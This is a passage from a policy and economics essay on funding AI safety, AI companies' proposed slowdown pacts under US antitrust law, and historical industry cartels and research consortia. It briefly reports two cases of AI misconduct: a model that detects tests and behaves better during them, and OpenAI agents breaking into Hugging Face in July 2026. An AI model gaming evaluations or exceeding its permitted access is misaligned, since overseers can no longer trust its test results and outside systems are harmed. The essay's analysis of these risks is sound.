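Competition leads the firms to do more of this training than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Suppose five firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical products) and doubling the safety training halves the accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, if the provider does little safety training itself, the firms' models get almost twice as much as would be best for the industry's profit. That may not be too much, because this benchmark leaves out the harm accidents do to customers.

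The provider may do too little safety work because it pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. For example, suppose that some extra training would cost it 20 and save each of ten firms 3. The training is worth 30 in total, but if bargaining gives the provider 40 percent of that, it would earn only 12 and so would not do it. A subsidy of just over 8 would change its decision. The ten firms could pay the subsidy themselves and still gain, but each would prefer to leave it to the others. An assurance contract could help them.

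The provider invests more in safety if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the amount of text its model handles, because charging by use leads firms to use the model less. In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum safety standard also raises investment in safety, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy considers only ordinary failures, such as toxic language and bad advice, not catastrophic risk. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Outside money is therefore most needed for preventing catastrophes, which is also the kind of safety that is hardest to measure.

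### What a sponsor can specify

The main objection to paying for results is that it can lead a company to neglect work the sponsor doesn't measure. Suppose a company has ten safety researchers, five working on problems that a prize committee scores and five looking for unknown dangers. A prize for the score gives the company a reason to move all ten to the scored problems. If it does, the score rises, but nobody is looking for unknown dangers. The sponsor gets more safety only if the company hires new people to pursue the prize, or if the score covers most of what matters.

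The auction of Bornstein and colleagues is open to this objection because it combines all aspects of safety into one number. Companies will raise whichever part of the score is cheapest to raise. Bornstein and colleagues measured how evenly an image classifier performed across racial groups. When they raised the minority share of the training images from 5 to 50 percent, the gap between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4 points. That is a real improvement in one property, but it doesn't show whether the others improved.

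Payment by sales also has a weakness, which is that inventors may inflate their sales to earn a larger buyout. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* takes this possibility into account. Kremer and colleagues also warn that firms may lobby for a standard with specifications that their own product meets and a rival's does not.

The pneumococcal standard worked because doctors knew which strains caused disease and could test whether a vaccine protected against them. Some kinds of AI safety can also be defined and tested. A sponsor could pay for software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws, for a device that lets inspectors check how a company uses its chips, or for a model that resists a defined set of attacks. The sponsor can keep the exact test questions secret, hire outsiders to try to break the product, and hold back part of the payment until the product has worked for several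 years.

Rare failures are much harder to specify. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a sponsor can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 tries under the same conditions. To show that it fails less than once in a million tries, the sponsor would need about 3 million such tests. Even that many would not be enough if real use differed from the tests, or if the model could detect a test and behave better during it. A sponsor can buy tools and defences against known dangers, but it cannot yet reliably order a model that will never cause a catastrophe.

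### When a prize speeds up a harmful race

A prize for being the first to reach a new capability adds to the reward that causes the race. If a sponsor adds 50 to the prize of 100 in the earlier example of Loury's patent race, each of the two firms raises its spending from 25 to 37, and the average wait falls from 2.0 years to 1.3. Speeding up the race is useful for a vaccine, but harmful for a technology that becomes more dangerous when firms hurry.

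Making the prize conditional on safety may not be enough. Take the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, again with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, and suppose that a sponsor offers a bonus worth half as much as success itself, which it pays only if there is no disaster. The effect depends on who receives it:

| Who receives the bonus | Leader's safety |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% |
| The winner | 23% |
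| Both firms | 38% |
| The runner-up | 67% |

A bonus for the winner makes the race slightly more dangerous, because it gives the runner-up another reason to overtake. A bonus for the runner-up works like a share of the winnings, except that the sponsor, not the winner, pays for it. The sponsor would have to limit it to firms that had a real chance of winning, or others would enter just to come second. The pneumococcal fund paid each supplier according to how much vaccine it promised to supply, so it did not reward only the fastest firm.

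Faster approval is one of the bonuses that Bornstein and colleagues suggest. If the safety score is unreliable, this bonus is riskier than cash because it could bring a dangerous model to market sooner. Cash is also risky because a company can spend a safety prize on capability research. A sponsor can reduce this risk by paying for specific safety work, or by giving the prizes to universities and small firms that are not in the race.

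Sponsors may also be unable to match the prize for being first. In Gan's model, arriving three months late lowers a company's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. If the commercial prize were worth $100 billion, a sponsor would have to pay the company about $4 billion to accept that delay, well over twice the size of the pneumococcal fund. A fund as large as the pneumococcal one could pay for many safety tools, but not for a long pause by the leading companies.

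## The view that agreements between rivals are the greater danger

Some people consider a pact between rival firms to slow down more dangerous than the race. Firms that sign such a pact agree to compete less, whereas a sponsor that pays for safer products leaves them competing. Critics argue that a pact would protect the companies already in the lead, and that safety is an easy excuse for collusion. They also argue that a company that fears its own technology can slow down alone or ask for a law.

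The dispute centres on US antitrust law, which protects competition. In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let rivals hold certain conversations about safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the big AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse but still see a place for properly structured safety talks. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", told the companies to stop pretending that they needed the law suspended to form a cartel, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

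### Why firms might want a slowdown anyway

A cartel is a group of rivals that agree to compete less, usually by fixing prices or limiting sales. Rivals can also agree to do less research, and they may profit from this even if the research is harmless. In the earlier example of Loury's patent race, which involves no danger, two firms could raise their joint profit from 43 to 64 by agreeing to spend less on research.

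A government that sees AI companies sign a pact can't tell whether they fear a catastrophe or want to save money. OpenAI, for one, has reason to save, since Townhall puts its likely loss for 2026 at about $14 billion. One contributor to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's collection of antitrust experts' views, points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The US government accused car makers of something similar in 1969, over smog controls.

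If rivals agreed to cut research because of a false alarm, customers would wait longer for inventions. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, customers also pay higher prices when rivals with a low spillover jointly cut their research. A safety pact is meant to reduce capability research, but customers lose as much from that reduction as they would from an ordinary cartel.

All this shows only that AI companies could have a selfish motive, not that they do. The terms of a pact could also help to distinguish that motive from fear of a disaster. The firms in Loury's model gain 21 by slowing down. If the pact required them to spend 22 on safety research when they signed, firms that saw no danger would refuse, but firms that feared a disaster might still sign.

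### Protection for the companies in the lead

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the public body that regulates it. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Townhall argues that compulsory audits would similarly favour large AI companies, because an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If an audit costs $50 million a year, for instance, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.5% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends 50%. Liability costs a company more only when its products do more harm. Townhall complains that Amodei's September essay leaves out liability, but his November proposals include it.

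Antitrust officials share some of this suspicion. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law with the Department of Justice. He said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Some smaller competitors agree. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

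Another worry is who would inspect the companies. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as the kind of organisation that should work inside AI companies. Sacks replied that METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative counters that part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The objection matters even to supporters of a pact, because the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett propose works only if every company trusts it. An auditor appointed by the government, or jointly by all the rivals, would be easier to defend.

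Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on what it limits. If every company must slow by the same proportion, their order stays the same, but pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires the leader to give up its lead. Newcomers would have little reason to object to such a pact unless it also required audits they couldn't afford.

Opponents of a pact disagree about whether companies should ask for a law instead. One of the Chamber's contributors wants the government to regulate frontier models in advance, because developers have shown that their incentives don't lead them to remove the risks. Sacks and Ferguson also distrust regulation when the leading companies request it.

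### What the Sherman Act forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the basic US antitrust law. Its first section forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so nobody can break it alone. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them.

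Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why a joint pause might be illegal per se. Competitors that agree to limit output usually break the law automatically, because they make a product scarcer and more expensive. Companies that agree to pause limit output by promising not to develop or release products. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. Because teams need some common rules to play at all, the Court still weighed the effects of those limits before striking them down. AI companies could argue that their industry is also a special case, but they would have to persuade a court first.

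Rivals might not be able to use safety to defend an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing the opposite.

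One of the Chamber's contributors thinks courts and agencies should keep to this rule. The contributor argues that if they accepted safety as an excuse for reducing competition, other industries would cite their own social goals as excuses, and antitrust agencies have no expertise in weighing such goals against each other.

Felstead replies that a court might treat frontier AI more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. This seems to be the best answer to the ruling on engineers. An engineer's client can choose to pay more for a safer design, but competition for customers is unlikely to protect people who aren't customers from a catastrophe.

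A company's lawyers may advise against a pact even if they expect to win in court. The case could take years, private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves the pact.

### What rivals may already do together

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts must judge a qualifying project by the rule of reason. Plaintiffs who win can claim only their actual damages, and a project's members may be able to recover their legal fees. The act covers experiments, tests of prototypes and exchanges of research information, so it could probably cover AI companies that test each other's models.

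The limit on damages can determine whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a joint safety project is worth $500 million to its members, who see a 20 percent chance of losing a lawsuit over $1 billion of damage. If the court can triple the damages, they expect to pay $600 million and drop the project. If damages are limited to the actual harm, they expect to pay $200 million, and the project is still worthwhile.

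However, the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause. The law firm Holland & Knight likewise concludes in *AI Pacing Agreements* that existing safe harbours, which shield defined kinds of conduct from liability, only partly protect pacing.

Companies also have little official guidance. In 2000 the FTC and the Department of Justice published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024, although Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. On February 23, 2026, the two agencies asked for public comments on new guidance, as the Mercatus Center records, and they were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, Stanley Woodward, the head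 of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited AI companies with concrete concerns to a meeting. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that the department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety.

Until the agencies publish something new, the closest model is their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which they told companies that they could generally share technical information about threats. The statement doesn't cover agreements about output or the timing of releases. Such guidance also binds only the agencies, although a court may find it persuasive when somebody else sues. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan, but Just Security warns that the answer often takes months.

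### Why a reliable pact is easier to attack

To win a case under section 1, a plaintiff has to prove that the companies had an agreement. The features that let rivals rely on a pact also supply much of the proof, as Felstead points out:

| Feature of a pact | How it helps to slow a race | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| A written commitment to pause | Each company knows what its rivals have promised | It proves that the companies did not decide separately |
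| A duty to tell rivals about a failed test | Everyone knows when to stop | It ties one company's output to another's results |
| Inspection | Cheats are more likely to get caught | It shows that the companies checked each other's restraint |
| A penalty for breaking the promise | Cheating stops being profitable | It shows that the restraint was binding |

The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague and their inspections weak. A vague promise is safer in court, but rivals have less reason to trust it, and so less reason to slow down.

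The main designs differ a great deal in legal risk:

| Design | Risk under section 1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | Low | It makes no agreement |
| Each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor | Medium | The companies have no direct contract, but one company's failed test stops another's work |
| The companies sign a formal pact to pause | High | A court may treat it as a limit on output and condemn it outright |
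| A law requires every company to pause | Very low | Companies that obey a law are not conspiring |

OpenAI's old promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safer project shows how easily a company can go from acting alone to coordinating with a rival. OpenAI could have decided alone to stop competing, but it would have needed the rival's consent to assist it, and Felstead thinks a court might have seen the result as an agreement to restrict output.

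Critics of a pact point to the first row of the table and tell worried companies to slow down alone. Companies sometimes do, and Holland & Knight report that OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next model after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But OpenAI had just had an accident, unlike its rivals. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, and no company did. A company that slows down alone stays out of court, but by Gan's figures most of the danger remains.

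### The lawsuit of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, mainly through Amodei's essay and the approving replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis on the same day. They say subscribers will get less for their money as a result. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when the companies signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

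The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous and that its development may need to slow down. But they argue that rivals are not allowed to decide among themselves that competition is too risky. This argument closely follows the ruling on engineers. They do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

The case raises the question of whether a public offer and public approval can amount to an agreement. The replies to Amodei named no pace or penalty, which should help the companies in court. If the plaintiffs win on this point, even pacing without a contract becomes risky, because a company could no longer safely announce that it would slow down if its rivals did.

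The plaintiffs may also find it hard to show that they lost anything. In a separate case, consumers claimed that Google's agreements with other companies had held back innovation in search engines. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would have existed without the agreements, as The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports. AI subscribers may similarly have to show that they would have had better models by now if the four companies had not spoken in favour of a slowdown.

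SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and take its part to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on November 16, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. The ruling concerns who must defend the case together and does not address whether anyone broke the law.

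### How narrow an exemption could be

Altman responded to the legal problem by saying that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a law before it begins. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver for such talks. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also says that companies need no exemption for genuine collaboration on safety and security, because the law doesn't prohibit it.

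They are probably right about the work they have in mind. Each company can decide on its own to let evaluators in, and rivals can exchange technical warnings, but neither step sets a common speed. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption for that purpose. Senator Josh Hawley had already ruled out giving such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

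A bill from July 2026 would create a much smaller safe harbour. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), companies could share information and help each other against certain security risks, such as the theft of American models. Senator Jim Banks is the bill's other Senate sponsor, and a supporter quoted by his office (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says that it also covers the loss of human control over AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before coordinating any action. Price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would remain illegal.

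The bill tries to deal with pretexts by making companies prove their motives. In the version the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, a company seeking protection must show that it acted in good faith and only for a permitted purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the conduct, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the Senate bill. These conditions make the exemption hard to abuse, but they leave honest companies at some risk, because a company may be unable to prove its good motives. The bill is also a poor fit for a joint slowdown, because a promise to work more slowly is neither information nor assistance.

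Felstead would go further, but would not give AI companies a general exemption. Congress could amend the research act to also protect limits on output that the companies can show reduce a specific risk. For example, the discovery of a dangerous capability could trigger a pause that is public, temporary and open to review. Those conditions would make the arrangement less useful to a cartel, which wants to restrict output for as long as possible without explaining why.

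The amendment would suit Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a failed test triggers the pause. It would work less well for a lasting speed limit like Gan's common rule, because companies would struggle to justify years of slow development as a series of temporary pauses. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at set danger thresholds, but also considers it the least likely in the near term.

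## What past agreements between rivals did to technology

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, agreements between rivals can advance a technology or hold it back, depending on how much each firm's research spills over to its rivals. Makers of chips, cars and sewing machines have tried such agreements. Four of those agreements left enough evidence to compare what the firms shared, what they restricted, who could check on them, and what happened to the technology.

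### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The US Department of Defense added up to $100 million a year, which brought the budget to about $200 million. Members also lent SEMATECH more than half of its 400 technical staff.

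SEMATECH's members shared research on how to manufacture chips. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and members could do any other research on their own. However, it did restrict outsiders. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license SEMATECH's findings for two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH dropped both rules.

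Anyone could check whether a member had paid its dues, and the minimum payment stopped members from leaving the cost to others. But the minimum was a burden on small firms. A company with $20 million in chip sales would have paid 5 percent of that, while one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3 percent.

SEMATECH soon shifted its focus to working with equipment makers. It spent less than $30 million on projects with them in 1989, and about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991. The shift spread the benefits more widely, because equipment makers could sell better machines to everyone. Some members had wanted more advanced manufacturing processes for themselves. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH now gave cash to equipment companies.

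Irwin and Klenow examined whether members ended up spending more or less on research in total. They considered two explanations of why firms would join:

- **Commitment:** members bind themselves to pay for research that also helps their rivals, which none of them would fund alone. Their total spending should rise, by up to 1 percent of sales.
- **Sharing:** members stop paying for the same experiment 14 times over. Their total spending should fall, although each learns as much as before.

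In their view only commitment justifies a subsidy, since firms already have good reason to save money by sharing.

The study covered 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, six of them members. It compared members with non-members, allowing for lasting differences between firms, changes that affected the whole industry, each firm's age, and its research spending the year before. Membership appeared to lower research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales, or about $300 million a year for the members in the sample.

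Irwin and Klenow concluded that the firms were mostly sharing research. By their formula, if each member paid the full 1 percent of its sales, it must have saved 2.4 percent of sales on its own research. Without the government's half of the budget, it would have saved 1.2 percent, still slightly more than it paid.

A fall in spending can also mean that the members learned less. Flamm and Wang point out in *SEMATECH Revisited* that firms that set research budgets together may cut them if spillovers are low. Spending data alone can't show whether the members did this or shared research efficiently. Productivity data might, but Irwin and Klenow's estimates were too imprecise. Members' profits rose compared with those of non-members, but they would in either case. The members were free to do their own research, which makes a deliberate cut less likely.

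Sharing research doesn't always reduce spending either. Suppose two firms each need preliminary research costing 60 before they can spend 40 on a product that will earn 90. Alone, each would lose 10, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends 70 and gains 20, and total research spending rises from 0 to 140. Flamm and Wang think this describes SEMATECH as plausibly as the account in which joint research replaces the members' own.

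Flamm and Wang also found mistakes in the original study. One estimate, which counted every firm equally, put the fall in members' research spending at 1.04 percentage points, when it should have been about 0.01. Another, which gave larger firms more weight, still showed a fall of about 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors, so they were a poor comparison for Intel. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the results still varied a lot depending on which firms and years were included. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

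The members' later spending is more convincing evidence. After the subsidy ended in 1996, they paid more than they had before. They must have found the research worth the money, which is what the participation constraint requires. It is less clear whether the public got its money's worth. American chip makers recovered after 1987, but the dollar also fell, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory chips to microprocessors.

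### The American car makers and smog

In 1955, American car makers agreed to license one another's patents on devices that reduce air pollution, and they also exchanged technical reports. The government had encouraged them to work together. On paper, the arrangement resembled SEMATECH without the subsidy.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest US automakers and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution-control devices, and in buying patents from outsiders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). According to Time, the government said the companies could have installed one device a year earlier than they did but agreed to wait. The device, which cost buyers $5 to $10, fed unburned gases from the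 crankcase back into the engine. The government also said the companies had called exhaust controls impossible for 1966 models, and changed their minds only because outside firms had developed similar devices. The companies denied any wrongdoing.

Such an agreement might appeal to carmakers because cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people other than the car's buyer, so a company can't charge much for it. A company that shows a device works also gives regulators a reason to require it on every car. Each company therefore has something to lose if a rival goes first, and patent sharing leaves the rival little to gain by doing so. Outside inventors don't sell cars, so they have no reason to hold back.

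A grand jury investigated for 18 months without bringing charges. The companies settled the civil case in October 1969 without admitting anything. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) summarises the settlement as barring them from sharing confidential information about the technology or conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) was narrower. It allowed lawful joint research but prohibited agreements to delay a device or restrict its development. The companies also had to license their older patents on the devices to anyone free of charge, and the Justice Department could inspect their records and interview their staff.

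No court measured the delay. Environmental Law Reporter records that twenty-two states and other plaintiffs brought their own suits over the alleged conspiracy, and that an appeals court dismissed them in 1976. The private plaintiffs had already conceded that their case did not concern proof of any specific delay, according to an earlier ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the agreement affected the technology, though it is good evidence of what worried the government.

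### The German car makers and clean diesel

A later case has a firmer factual basis, because the companies admitted their part. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had illegally limited competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) reprints the announcement.

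The technology injects a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly takes more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies' engineers met regularly to discuss the technology, and between June 2009 and October 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that this agreement let them avoid competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it.

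OCCRP's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations* reports that Volkswagen had to pay €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel to the authorities. The companies could easily check one another by taking apart a rival's car and looking at the size of its tank, but the authorities learned of the agreement from a member.

BMW Group says that it built its tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognised this. If so, the agreement did not fully control what at least one company sold. The Commission dropped a charge about filters for petrol cars for lack of evidence, according to the law firm Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*. The case was the first in which the Commission treated an agreement to limit technical development as a cartel.

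Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Colluding Against Environmental Regulation*, explain why companies would break a pollution rule together when they might not dare to alone. A company that does much worse than its rivals attracts attention, but if all of them do equally badly, none stands out. Suppose that a small tank saves a company €100 million, and that the fine for inadequate cleaning is €300 million:

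| | Chance of being caught | Expected gain from the small tank | Fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company uses small tanks | 60% | −€80 million | More than €167 million |
| All companies use small tanks | 20% | €40 million | More than €500 million |

A fine that deters a company acting alone does not deter companies acting as a group. In an earlier summary of the work, Alé-Chilet and colleagues therefore suggest that environmental laws could impose special fines for joint behaviour.

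To estimate the harm, Alé-Chilet and colleagues built a model of the European car market from 2007 to 2018 and compared it with one in which the companies had not colluded. They found that collusion benefited both the companies and their customers. But after counting the extra pollution, they estimated that society lost between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the total fine. These estimates depend on the model's account of what the companies would otherwise have built, but they show how an agreement can benefit customers and still do harm if it holds back technology that protects other people.

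### The sewing-machine pool

In the 1850s several American companies held patents on different parts of the sewing machine, and none could make a good machine without infringing someone else's. After years of lawsuits, three manufacturers and the inventor Elias Howe formed the first patent pool in US history, which lasted from 1856 to 1877. The members could use one another's patents. Other manufacturers had to pay a royalty, at first $15 a machine, or risk a lawsuit. The pool enforced its own licences, and no competition authority existed to oversee it.

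In *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser compared the number of sewing-machine patents by pool members and outsiders before, during and after the pool. Patent counts can mislead, because firms that have stopped suing one another may no longer bother to patent small improvements, so they also tracked how many stitches a minute the machines could sew. Improvement in speed slowed when the pool formed and picked up only after it ended. They concluded that the pool "appears to have discouraged patenting and innovation", above all among its members, as the patent-law blog Written Description (2012) reports.

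The pool slowed research and also pushed some of it towards a worse technology. In later work, Lampe and Moser found that outsiders patented more improvements to the chain stitch, which could replace the pool's lockstitch but comes undone more easily.

The timing fits their explanation, but the pool ended when its last important patent expired, and the expiry alone could have made it easier to improve the machines. Evidence from a single industry also can't show what pools usually do.

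For that reason, Lampe and Moser then studied 20 industries in which patent pools formed in the 1930s, when the US government was unusually tolerant of them. They compared changes in patenting in fields affected by a pool with changes in related fields. Patenting fell by 16 percent after a pool formed. The fall was concentrated in fields where the pool had combined competing firms' patents on substitutes, meaning technologies that do the same job.

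### A test for patent pools

Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole showed in *Efficient Patent Pools* (2004) that a patent pool lowers prices when its patents are complements, meaning that users need them together, but raises prices when they are substitutes.

Suppose two owners each hold one patent on a machine. One buyer would pay up to $120 more than the machine costs to make, the next $119, and so on. If manufacturers pass on a total royalty of *P* dollars per machine, they sell about 120 − *P* machines.

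In the first case, the patents are complements. If one owner charges $40, the other sells 80 − *r* licences at a royalty of *r*, and earns the most by also charging $40. The total royalty is then $80, and each owner sells 40 licences and earns $1,600. A pool earns the most by charging $60 for both patents together, which sells 60 licences and earns each owner $1,800. Buyers pay less and the owners earn more, because an owner setting its royalty alone ignores the sales that the other loses as a result.

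If either patent is enough on its own, separate owners undercut each other until the royalty is close to zero. A pool would still charge $60, so in this case it only removes competition.

Most patents fall somewhere between these extremes. The table shows what happens as the second patent adds more to the value of each machine:

| The second patent adds | Total royalty if the owners license separately | Total royalty in a pool | Each owner's income from the pool | Most an owner could earn by undercutting the pool |
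|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $60 | $1,800 | Almost $3,600 |
| $10 | $20 | $60 | $1,800 | Almost $3,000 |
| $30 | $60 | $60 | $1,800 | Almost $1,800 |
| $50 | $80 | $60 | $1,800 | Almost $600 |

The last column assumes that members may also license their patents separately. In the second row, a manufacturer that uses only one patent makes a machine worth $10 less, but it will still leave the pool if that patent costs less than $50. An owner can take all 60 sales at just under $50 each, which brings in far more than half the pool's income. The other owner will do the same, and the pool's price will collapse. In the last row, an owner would have to charge less than $10 to attract any manufacturer, so it does not undercut the pool.

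Separate licensing thus undoes the pools that raise prices without affecting the one that lowers them. Lerner and Tirole proved that the requirement matters only if a pool would otherwise do harm. A regulator can therefore insist on the right to license separately without knowing how the patents relate to each other, which the owners understand much better. Owners who object reveal that they have something to lose from competition. The result is less reliable if the owners deal with each other for years and quietly agree not to undercut one another.

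The test also covers a pool's effect on current prices but not on future inventions. The sewing-machine patents were largely complements, so that pool might well have passed, but the machines improved more slowly while it lasted.

### What the useful agreements had in common

| | What the firms shared | What they restricted | Who could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Manufacturing research, staff | Outsiders' early access | Members and the government as funder | Members kept paying without a subsidy |
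| US car makers | Patents, technical reports | Allegedly, when each installed new devices | Regulators and outside inventors, in part | A settlement, with no proven delay |
| German car makers | Technical plans | Tank sizes | One another | More pollution, by a model's estimate |
| Sewing-machine pool | Patents | Outsiders' use of them | The pool itself | Slower improvement |

SEMATECH is the only one of the four agreements that can reasonably be said to have helped technology. Its members shared part of their work and remained free to compete on the rest. The German companies, by contrast, agreed on how good each one's product would be. The European Commission drew a similar distinction in a letter it sent with its decision, *Case AT.40178* (2021). It did not object to a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, common quality standards for AdBlue, or joint work on dosing software.

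The US car makers and the sewing-machine companies both shared their patents, but a firm has less reason to invent something if its rivals will get it for nothing. SEMATECH addressed this by requiring members to pay for the joint research whether or not they expected to gain the most from it.

These four cases are a small, non-random sample. Antitrust authorities investigate agreements that look harmful, and cartels that nobody reports don't appear in the record. Economists also tend to study consortia that were large or famous. The evidence that pools of substitutes discourage invention is the broadest, covering many industries, but it measures patents rather than product quality.

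For AI developers, the closest parallel to SEMATECH is joint work on safety tests, with each company free to do more on its own. But the companies would have to keep capability research out of the joint work. SEMATECH never needed such a limit, because its purpose was to help its members catch up with foreign rivals.

A pact to slow down AI looks more like the German agreement, because it limits what each company may build. But the German companies limited a technology that protected the public, while an AI pact would limit one that the pact's supporters consider dangerous. If such agreements do hold technology back, whether that counts for or against a pact depends on whether faster AI development is good or dangerous. The four cases can't settle that question, because none involved a technology that might cause a catastrophe for everyone.

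They do point to a specific risk in shared safety standards. If AI companies agree on which tests to run, they may also reach an understanding that nobody will run more. No company would then look careless beside its rivals, and customers might accept cheaper models while other people bore the added risk. A pact could guard against this by setting only a minimum and guaranteeing each member the right to exceed it, to say so publicly, and to license its own safety methods to anyone. As with patent pools, a company that objected to those terms would reveal something about why it joined.

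## Whether promises hold without an enforcer

People who favour conditional promises expect AI companies to keep their word because if one broke it, its rivals would stop holding back. People who favour a public authority expect companies to drop their promises once keeping them becomes expensive. The chemical and nuclear power industries both set up schemes to police themselves after serious accidents, but only the nuclear companies gave their scheme real power over its members.

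### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

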